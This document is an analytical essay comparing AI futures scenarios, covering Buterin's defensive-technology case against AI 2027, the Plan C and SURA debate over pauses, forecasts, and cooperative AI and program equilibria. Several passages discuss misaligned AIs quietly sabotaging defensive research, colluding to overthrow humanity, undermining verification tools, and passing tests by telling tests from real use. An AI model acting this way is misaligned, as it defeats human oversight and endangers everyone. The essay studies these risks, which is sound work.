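The reader who quoted these passages doubted several of them because of cost. Batteries are far too expensive to store several days' power, although large installations that compress air or pump water uphill can do so more cheaply. Growing food under artificial light is inefficient. Small nuclear reactors might suit remote parts of Alaska that now ship in diesel, but would struggle to compete with ordinary power stations. The reader also expected most scientists to prefer to specialize, but liked the idea of drawing backup power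 from electric cars and agreed that successful projects would work with the grid.

The objection about batteries challenges the core of the scenario's business model. A battery that fills and empties every day can earn money about 1,800 times in five years, while extra batteries that a town needs only for a week-long blackout might earn money once. Selling services to the grid can shrink Nielsen's problem by paying for a few hours of backup, but someone still has to pay for the remaining days out of public spirit or fear.

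This funding gap also helps explain why, in the scenario, rich communities can afford backup systems that last for days while poorer regions remain exposed to every grid failure. The scenario's term for this is "resilience inequality," and the reader found it believable. It would be worse in Buterin's pandemic, because infections, unlike blackouts, can spread from a poor district to a rich one. A district without filters or testers could keep its local reproduction number above 1 and go on reinfecting its neighbors.

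These backups are less useful against an attacker who plans. If many towns used the same software to balance their power, one flaw in it could let an attacker cut power to all of them at once. A seed co-op also can't restrain a company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. The scenario touches on competition, but it largely assumes that no AI suddenly becomes much more capable than the people around it. *AI 2027* assumes the opposite, so its readers will find little here about the dangers that worry them most.

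### Putting numbers on the scenarios

The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about milestones in both scenarios, and offered $5,000 in prizes to the eight people who wrote the best comments. The contest ended in November 2025. The questions make a vague future easier to check, but they close in 2030, so they cover only the first half of a scenario that runs to 2035.

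In the Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2031, will a unified digital identity protocol enable interaction*, 76 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that one digital identity protocol would work with financial, legal and civic systems by then. Such a protocol would make the scenario's local self-government over the internet much easier, since a community could confirm who its members are. The low figure suggests that this part of the d/acc world will arrive late, if at all. A supporter of d/acc might see some benefit in the delay, because whoever controlled a protocol that people needed for banking, contracts and voting would have a great deal of power.

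The other forecast, Metaculus' *In which year will AI infrastructure account for 10% or more*, is about AI's electricity use. Its 94 forecasters put an 86 percent chance on AI using less than a tenth of the world's electricity until at least 2031. Arguments listed beside the forecast include that demand from AI is growing by 30 percent a year, which would nearly quadruple it in five years, and that AI could reach 10 percent between about 2035 and 2040. On that estimate, the strain on the grid would be heaviest just as the scenario ends, and local power would become more valuable.

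### Tools or defenses

The companion scenario is about tool AI, meaning advanced systems that people can control. They are often built for a narrow purpose and given little ability to act on their own. For example, a tool might propose a new drug, and a scientist would decide whether to test it. Petrini and Erkers ask whether such systems could deliver most of what people hope to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at nearly every kind of thinking.

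The two scenarios prevent harm from AI at different stages. In the Tool AI world, developers avoid building systems that pursue goals independently. This works only as long as nearly all capable developers hold back, because their restraint does not stop an autonomous AI that someone else builds. In the d/acc world, people assume that some will build or misuse dangerous technology, so they protect the possible victims. This fails if attacks improve faster than the protections, or if the people most at risk cannot afford them.

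According to the Tool AI report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred that future, at least in the near term. This surprised the same reader, because a ban on AI agents had won only one of 39 votes in a survey the reader ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, though the survey question implied a permanent ban. Someone from the project replied that the interviewees mostly saw Tool AI as a temporary arrangement that would let society get used to powerful tools first and build AGI later, when it was better prepared.

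People can pursue both at once, and Erkers discussed how to combine them in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Restraint by developers would give communities time to build defenses, and those defenses would limit the damage when somebody broke the rules. Buterin already leans toward this combination, as he wants AI to work like a "mecha suit" for the human mind, a powerful machine that its wearer steers.

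The hard part is persuading developers to build tools when autonomous systems might earn more. In another podcast, the project's team asked Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute to stress-test the Tool AI scenario, including its incentives and its use of liability. A company well ahead of its rivals would have the most to gain from ignoring limits on autonomy, and the microgrids and air filters of the d/acc world would not give anyone the authority to stop it.

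## Should one developer lead? Buterin against AI 2027 and Plan C

Local power and clean air do little to restrain a company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether such a company should exist. Some think a long lead would give a careful developer time to make its AI safe before a careless one catches up, but Buterin thinks such a lead would make defense hopeless. He argued this against *AI 2027* in July 2025 and against Scott Alexander in November 2026.

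### A strong leader in a world that stands still

Most critics of *AI 2027* attacked its dates, and Buterin also expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027. He notes that even if the length of the tasks AI can do alone kept doubling every seven months, AI would not be able to do tasks as long as a whole human career until the mid-2030s. But his complaint is that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power within a few years while everyone else's ability to produce things and protect themselves stays roughly where it was.

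In AI 2027's pessimistic ending, engineered diseases kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. This is hard to believe because, even in that ending, the scenario's infographic lists cures for cancer and aging by 2029, along with the means to copy a mind into a computer. Buterin thinks people with such medicine would probably also have a wearable device that makes and injects treatments for new infections as they appear.

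This argument shows that, to be consistent, anyone who forecasts very fast technological progress also has to explain what the rest of the world does with it, but it does not show that the defenders would win. *AI 2027* has an explanation, though it is mostly implicit. In the story, nearly all new technology by 2030 comes from the AIs that are planning the attack. Much of the later argument is about whether that is likely.

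### Three conditions for defense

Buterin admits that his countermeasures would save only "a small community of hobbyists" unless three conditions hold. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defenses at once. It must also not control the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defense.

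Buterin thinks security could either stay under local control or lose it. Some countries have strong national police commands and others have local forces, and AI may force all of them to rebuild their security systems from scratch. Governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American data company, or they could combine local development with open-source technology. "We just need to make the right choice," he writes. That may be hard, because a city that wants the best protection has a good reason to buy the strongest AI on the market. If every city does so, they will all have the same supplier, even though no one planned it.

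Buterin expects computer security to eventually favor defenders, and he has a specific proposal for countering mass persuasion. Pessimists usually assume that these other two conditions can't be met.

### A loyal AI against persuasion

A very persuasive AI would not need to defeat anyone's defenses if it could convince people that defenses were unnecessary and that anyone building them was a criminal. Buterin hopes a more fragmented internet will make this harder. Although the move away from a few dominant platforms such as Twitter is chaotic, he welcomes it because he wants information to come from many independent sources.

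He also wants every person to have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. One early version, the Taiwanese app Message Checker, scans messages on the user's phone, and similar tools can check web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. People already have a reason to pay for these tools, which protect them from scams. The personal AI could be somewhat weaker than an AI trying to manipulate its user, because the user would be thinking too. The proposal assumes that recognizing manipulation takes less ability than carrying it out. That seems plausible for a crude scam, but much less certain for a message that contains only true statements and omits an important fact.

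Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools within *AI 2027*'s timeline would be very difficult. He suggests that if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions. He says many such people he has met already consult several AIs. This goal is more achievable, but it again makes the outcome depend on a small group, which is the feature of *AI 2027* he wants to avoid.

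Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that defensive AI will arrive in time. Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Yudkowsky asked where the AI is that talks people out of these delusions, and why nobody built it beforehand, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead. He added that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Yudkowsky had not yet read Buterin's essay, and his comment is aimed at people who expect defense to keep up by default, whereas Buterin expects it to need deliberate effort. Still, the chatbot example counts against Buterin's timetable, because the harm was visible and the technology needed to counter it was largely the same as the technology causing it.

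Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has a more basic objection to personal AI. He points out that in the ending where everyone dies, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain only thinks it has solved the problem. A university or small company might solve it in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI might already be obstructing such work through regulation and distractions. Eli Lifland, a co-author, thinks it matters more whether people can learn to *test* an AI's loyalty. The misaligned AIs would then have to keep humans from discovering the test, which could be hard for AIs only somewhat smarter than people.

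### What Buterin would change in policy

Much of Buterin's policy advice is standard among people concerned about AI safety. He supports slowing superintelligence down, requiring AI companies to be more transparent, and funding alignment research, except where it becomes a way of making AI more capable. Tamper-resistant hardware, which he also proposes, would help protect a city's defenses and help inspectors verify a treaty on advanced chips. But he warns that exempting armed forces from such a treaty could increase the danger.

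Buterin argues that defense is unrealistic precisely when one group gets far ahead in AI. He is answering the many opponents of open-weight models who believe that defense is unrealistic and that the only hope is for a well-meaning group to reach superintelligence first. On his view, spreading technology can be a safety measure, and an idealist who joins the leading American laboratory to help it beat China may be making the world less safe, because nobody else could resist the leader's AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

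Buterin also prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves." In the second approach, a dominant power could try to watch everyone and stop each threat before it developed, but a powerful AI might take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. He calls his arguments speculative and asks only that people treat the details of *AI 2027* the same way.

### Who would build the defenses?

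In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) posted Buterin's essay to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and answered it passage by passage. He accepted that hostility to open source becomes riskier if Buterin is right about defense, that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology, and that people should not assume that building one dominant AI is the only path. He also suspected that a real attack would be messier than the one in AI 2027, which he and his co-authors had kept simple to save space.

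However, he rejected the preference for armor as a general rule. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is not feasible. With superintelligence, he thinks people should focus on keeping whichever AIs are currently strongest aligned, even if some weaker ones are not. He would do this through international regulation, which he expects could work even if attack is generally easier than defense. He compared the result to the United Nations Security Council, a single authority but not a dangerous one. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that five countries, including the two racing to build advanced AI, can each veto the Council's decisions.

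The most serious objection to Buterin's essay is that it assumes someone will supply the filters, sensors and personal medical devices. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied that in *AI 2027* AI would make all of these, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a defense threatened the coalition's plan, its AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski also thought a truly plural world might be hard to reach even with thousands of leading companies, because they would all train AI by similar methods on similar data.

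Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, wondered whether the AIs could hold back without being caught. Suppose OpenBrain's employees want better defenses because they do not want to die. They could ask their AI for the 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for their own list. If the AI had left out a great idea that the experts included, that would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI to stop doing so. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably would not make this much effort.

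Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. Most people do not want OpenAI to gain enormous power without accountability. Outside experts could easily list ten ways to prevent this, and the company might be doing none of them. Nobody treats that as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what the company should do. An AI could similarly fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected that the comparison understates the employees' power. A few nonprofits could not change OpenAI's behavior, but the American government and most of civil society together could, and a company united in suspicion of its own AI would be more like that coalition. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees did not.

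That exchange narrows the disagreement. If the people in charge already distrust their AI, they have a fair chance of getting useful defenses from it. But if they trust it, as they do in the story, they need an independent source, which means a rival developer with a nearly equal AI that is on their side.

Even then, the rival's AI might join the attack. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. One commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might do better by siding with humans against the others for 80 percent of the future's resources than by accepting a three-way split. Another, Thane Ruthenis, replied that humans could not enforce such a deal because they would have to check it with tools the AI had made, which it would sabotage. Finnveden also doubted that humanity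 could credibly offer so much.

Kokotajlo ended his main comment by challenging Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, with a page on defenses that people could start building now, a page on where the story changes, and up to three pages on why the misaligned AIs then fail to take over. He predicted that the attempt would expose problems. For example, Buterin would have to say who builds the tools for resisting an AI's persuasion, given that nobody can build them until 2028 and by then OpenBrain's AI may already be working against anyone who tries.

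Buterin did not reply in the thread during the next three months. The Foresight Institute's scenario for 2035, to which he contributed, comes closest to an answer, but it does not include a misaligned AI that a government trusts. Kokotajlo's challenge is fair, because writing a story means putting events in order, and the order is the weak point of Buterin's case. Sensors and filters that people install before the leader pulls away do not depend on the leader's goodwill, but any they plan to invent afterwards probably do.

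### How much a lead is worth

Kokotajlo also conceded that a friendly AI could defeat any particular plan of attack if its side prepared in time. He expected it to lose anyway if it were six months behind, because the stronger AI might think of a plan the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months. On his view, a company that did this work would probably fall too far behind for its AI to protect anyone.

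Davidson thought a six-month delay "seems fine," because an AI takeover would need infrastructure that takes years to build. He concluded that Buterin's argument is good news for a world in which only one company solves alignment, and a reason not to merge all the companies into one project. But defenders face physical delays too. If air filters take three years to install, a friendly AI that arrives six months late is useful only if the installation is already well under way.

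Whether six months is a long time also depends on how AI capability grows. As Buterin told 80,000 Hours, if two AIs' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. A leader that starts out 1.25 times as capable as its follower stays 1.25 times as capable.

Now suppose that each AI also speeds up its own improvement, so that its capability after *t* years is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the time at which the formula reaches infinity. (The equation dx/dt = kx² gives this curve when k = 1.) If *T* is 2 years for the leader and 2.5 years for the follower, the ratio between them is (2.5 − *t*)/(2 − *t*). This ratio also begins at 1.25, but it grows without limit as *t* approaches 2. The last column of the table is for a follower only three months behind, with *T* = 2.25.

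| Years from the start | Exponential growth | Self-accelerating growth, six months behind | Self-accelerating growth, three months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.25 | 6 | 3.5 |

The figures are an illustration, not a forecast, and no one can measure an AI's power on a scale like this. In the six-month column, the follower stays exactly half a year behind the leader, but the gap in capability grows much larger. A follower with 80 percent of the leader's capability might be able to check it, but one with a sixth probably could not. Kokotajlo's preference for a three-month lead over a six-month one also makes sense here, though by the end even three months leaves the follower far behind.

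Real growth cannot reach infinity. Eventually a shortage of chips, energy or time for experiments would slow the leader down, and the follower could then catch up. The outcome would depend on what the leader did in the meantime. A sudden leap of the kind Buterin fears, such as nanotechnology or a method that multiplied computing power by 100, could make the gap wider than it is on either curve.

People can test which curve is right by measuring how long each doubling of capability takes. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, while under self-accelerating growth of this kind, each takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three). The seven-month doubling that Buterin cited in 2025 fits exponential growth, but it is weak evidence about the future. It measures the length of tasks, not power over rivals, and it comes from a period when people still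 did most AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that growth will speed up once AI does the research itself.

Measurements of the gap between countries do not settle the question either. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argued on LessWrong that the United States was far enough ahead of China to slow down for, say, a month. Another user then estimated the lead from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A Chinese model released in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 162, and the first American model to beat that score had come out in April. That makes the gap about six months, as *AI 2027* had predicted for mid-2026. But a steady six-month gap fits both curves. A better warning sign would be the leader's own doubling times clearly getting shorter.

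### Plan C

By late 2026 the argument had shifted from a fictional company to the conduct of real ones. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) divides plans for surviving superintelligence into two groups. His "Plan A" is broader than the agreement in *AI 2040* and covers any global pause, ideally one lasting decades. People would use the time to work on alignment, make humans more intelligent, or strengthen the pause so it could last indefinitely.

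"Plan C" is for a world in which nobody achieves such a pause and the race continues. It relies on companies that Alexander calls "alignment-pilled," meaning that they take seriously the danger of AI with the wrong aims. It has four steps:

1. These companies get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. On the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause together.
3. They spend their joint lead, perhaps two months or six, on alignment research. Alexander calls this burning the lead.
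4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before a less careful company would have released its own.

Plan C delays the pause until the last moment so that AIs that are almost superintelligent can help with the research. In the six-month column above, a leader would have half a year before its rival caught up, whether it paused at the start or after 1.9 years. Pausing later would give it an assistant 20 times as capable. However, the leader would by then also be six times as capable as its nearest rival, so Plan C's preferred timing is the worst for a balance of power.

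Alexander calls Plan C dangerous and prefers a global pause. He wrote the essay because he thinks people around him are abandoning Plan C as a fallback. Until about 2023, he says, people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and mainly prepared for something like Plan C. After ChatGPT alerted the public, they put more effort into a pause, which he thinks was right. But he thinks many now treat Plan C as discredited or as a trick to excuse faster development.

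He names the opposing view SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness." According to SURA, a company that understands the danger must stop even if it expects its competitors to continue. Its employees, including those who work on safety, should quit. Likewise, a country that understands the danger should restrict AI even if its rivals do not. Alexander objects that this strategy includes no plan in case the others keep racing.

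His case depends on how much of humanity's chance of survival comes from Plan C rather than a global pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would save humanity 85 percent of the time, while Plan C would save it 30 percent of the time without a pause. The pause then contributes 8.5 percentage points to the chance of survival, and Plan C contributes 27. Damaging Plan C to make a pause slightly more likely would be a bad trade. But if Plan C works only 2 percent of the time, it contributes less than 2 points, so damaging it would lose little.

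The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes come from Plan C. He is unsure how likely Plan C is to succeed and respects those who consider it nearly hopeless. But he doubts that people have to choose between the two, because educating politicians and persuading companies to care about alignment help both, though not equally. He thinks reasonable calls to stop will do more good than harm even for Plan C, and that only extreme ones will damage it. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an exceptionally good reason to continue.

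### What if everyone reasoned this way?

In his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin compares Plan C with a post on X by an American technology entrepreneur, which he describes as openly domineering. He says Alexander's version is wiser and more careful in tone, but that in practice both plans rest on the same argument, that because advanced AI could do great harm, responsible people must build it before irresponsible people can.

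Buterin judges this by a rule he learned partly from Alexander's essays of the 2010s, that people should treat others in a way that would make the world better if everyone did the same. One of those essays distinguished weapons that favor whoever is right from weapons that work equally well for anyone. Honest argument is the first kind, at least in good conditions. People who rely on violence or emotional rhetoric can win only by luck, because these work equally well for anyone. Buterin regards Plan C as the exact opposite of these ideals. He adds that in many human conflicts both sides sincerely believe they are right and have good reasons for it. He thinks that when people in that position show no mercy to their opponents, the effects are hard to tell apart from those of selfishness.

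Buterin believes that AI thinkers around San Francisco have shifted from building large coalitions to building small ones, and that this shift explains both the crude and the refined versions of the plan. He sympathizes with developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere, who see a few American companies trying to get far ahead and asking the world to trust them. He says he has only medium confidence in all of this, and that anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy."

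The earlier illustration shows why his rule matters in practice. Suppose both companies decide that they are the responsible one and work 25 percent faster. The leader's *T* falls from 2 years to 1.6, and the follower's falls from 2.5 to 2. Superintelligence arrives almost five months sooner, and the lead shrinks from six months to less than five. When everyone follows the first step of Plan C, the companies therefore have less time to spend in the third step.

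Alexander can reply that some companies really are more careful than others. That may be true, but a rival cannot easily verify it. The rival sees a company that is racing today and promising to pause later, and the pause depends on people keeping their word when they are close to enormous power. The Chinese government has even less reason to believe the promise. Plan C therefore gives rivals a reason to speed up, whether or not that is the intention.

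Alexander replied to Buterin that he too favors bargains in which everyone wins, which is why his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree, but he denied that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails, and he offered four comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks American party politics is vicious. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not want a country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he calls terrible, so that bad people do not dominate it.

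In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this part of the answer and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens responds by preparing to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too. In another, a new social network is so addictive that it is killing its users, and a competitor builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe after everybody has joined.

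The two sets of comparisons differ in what happens when the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory does not endanger humanity, but the safer social network kills people until its owners fix it. Alexander's comparisons fit better if a careful company's superintelligence would probably be safe, and Pace's fit better if it would be only a little less dangerous than a careless company's. The Mexican example also includes a government strong enough to stop both sides. Alexander designed Plan C for a world in which no government does so, which leaves no one to answer Pace's question about whom to arrest.

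### Conditional pauses and short leads

Companies have more options than quitting the race or continuing until the last moment. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps stopped all research toward them. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and products. If its pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

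This limits how much of its lead a company gives up. A company with a six-month lead that pauses alone for one month still has five months left, and it learns whether its rivals will follow. It also gives them evidence of its intentions, which under Plan C they would not get until the end. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, without negotiating a definition with competitors.

Alexander proposes instead that companies promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that this is always easier than persuading one company to stop. A conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Companies under Plan C would face the same difficulty with only weeks to spare, because they would have to recognize that superintelligence was imminent and agree on how far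 behind everyone else was.

They may also have very little lead to use. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C. On this account, the company intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to work on alignment, and then gamble on a single act that ends the danger. CA23 grants that few other groups have laid out a complete plan, and that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, but expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it is time to pause. Alexander's plan could still use the careful companies' *joint* lead over the rest, if Anthropic's closest competitors were willing to join the pause.

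The AI Futures Project does not think any lead America now has is long enough. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed ways to slow the most advanced AI development but called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build such AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to cooperate.

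Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This is closer to Irving's conditional pause than to Plan C, because the United States would give up some of its lead at the beginning, when the capability gap is still small.

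Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. This would weaken the feedback that makes leads more valuable over time. In the AI Futures Project's computer model, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays in the same model would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for office work. A company with less than a month's lead could lose most or all of it by waiting alone, but no company would lose its place if the rule applied to all of them.

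## Cooperative AI: building systems that can bargain and keep agreements

If AI companies agreed to wait before using their new models, each would want to know that the others were really waiting. Cooperative AI is the study of problems like this, in which several parties could all do better by cooperating but fail to do so. Researchers want AI systems to help, either as tools for human negotiators or as agents that negotiate on someone's behalf.

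*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed the field and distinguished it from alignment. It describes alignment as a vertical problem, between a person and the AI that acts for her, and cooperative AI as a horizontal one, between two or more people or organizations that may each have their own AI. Solving the first problem does not solve the second, because perfectly obedient AIs would still help two armies fight over the same hill.

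The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, supports this research. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $1 million each in 2026 for research on how to keep the world safe when many different actors build and deploy millions of interacting agents. This is close to the central question about a plural AI future.

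### Four abilities

Dafoe and colleagues list four abilities that cooperation needs, and illustrate them with self-driving cars. Suppose the cars belong to two rival taxi companies.

A car must first understand what the other company's car wants, what it believes and how it will respond. If the other car starts edging across several lanes, for example, it helps to know whether it is trying to reach an exit. But a rival may have reasons to hide its goals, beliefs and likely responses.

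The cars also need to communicate. Two brands of car could drive safely in a close convoy if each could signal the other before braking, and a car in front could warn those behind about debris. They need a shared code for this and some reason to believe the messages, since a company could gain a little time by sending false warnings that cleared a lane.

Agents that can't rely on each other's promises may need a way to commit to them. Suppose car A wants to cross a busy road. Car B would make room if it were sure that A would keep moving and not stay in B's lane, but A could promise this and then break its word. A commitment device, such as a contract with a penalty, either penalizes A for breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible. The most useful commitments are often conditional, such as "I will do this if you do that." Dafoe and colleagues give the example of American states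 that have agreed to award their electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states agree to do the same.

Institutions are the rules, norms and organizations that make the other three easier. A city or an industry body could set a fair price for driving at rush hour or for sharing video from the cars' cameras, which neither taxi company could do. A public record of broken promises would also let cars refuse favors to a company that often cheated.

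### A game between two companies

Commitment is the hardest of the four because cooperation can fail even when everyone understands the situation and can talk freely. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies have agreed on a safety rule, and each can either keep it (cooperate) or secretly break it (defect). The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

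| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the companies play only once, A does better by defecting, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, because each company would still gain by breaking its promise.

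Repetition can change the result. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let *δ* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. This weight is lower if the company is impatient or thinks the game may end soon. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). Defecting now brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good if

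3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. The threat of permanent retaliation is believable because, once both companies expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

This solution has several weaknesses. If the companies know which round is the last, they will defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A single false alarm permanently ends cooperation. If both companies start out expecting the other to defect, they can stay stuck at a payoff of 1 each no matter how much they value the future.

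For AI companies, the weight of the next round may also fall at the worst time. Suppose a company sees a 60 percent chance that it will soon be too far ahead for anyone to punish it. Its *δ* is then at most 0.4, so defecting is worth about 5.7 and cooperating is worth 5. An agreement that held while the companies were close could therefore break down as one neared a decisive lead, which is when Alexander's Plan C would have them pause together.

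### Programs that read each other's code

AI systems can show each other how they make decisions, which people mostly can't do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is in program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

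*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both companies submit CliqueBot, each gets 3 in a single round. If one company switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the company that switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

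CliqueBot is fragile, because two programs that do the same thing won't cooperate if one has an extra space in its code. A more flexible program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one within a set length, and otherwise defects. No other program can exploit DupocBot, since it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too.

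Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here S is "both programs cooperate." The code implies that if a short enough proof of S exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. By the theorem, such a proof does exist, so both programs find it and cooperate.

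Small differences in such rules can greatly affect the outcome. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so with the payoffs above DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left this pairing as an open problem in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which applies the same theory to companies that read each other's bylaws.

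Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Two programs that always ran each other would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that sometimes act without simulating. For example, a program might cooperate outright one time in ten, and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. A program that always defects would then average a payoff of only 1.4 against it.

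All of this depends on each player actually running the code it shows the other. Duclaux and colleagues show that if each player can secretly substitute a program that looks the same to the other but behaves differently, cooperation disappears and the players are back in the ordinary one-round game. Their example is an AI that people can test only from outside. If the AI can tell a test from a real deal, passing the test proves little. Today's leading AIs are hard to check in any other way, because nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a large model the way they can read a short program.

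A more practical approach is for AIs to write simple programs that bargain for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can understand such programs. The study asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 percent after a tool had also scrambled every other name in the code.

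Reading need not be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose the reader always recognizes honest programs and lets a disguised defector through with probability *p*. The defector scores 5 if it gets through and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4*p*. This beats the honest payoff of 3 only if *p* exceeds one half. But the 239 strategies came from a public library, and their authors were not trying to fool an AI. A rival with a stronger model might write code that fooled the reader far more often.

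Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also ran ten rounds in which agents using the model Kimi K2 read their opponents' previous programs and then rewrote their own. They then simulated a population in which successful types of agent became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of agents instructed to deceive. In a second game, which involved collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their own score displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

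### Miscoordination and conflict in experiments

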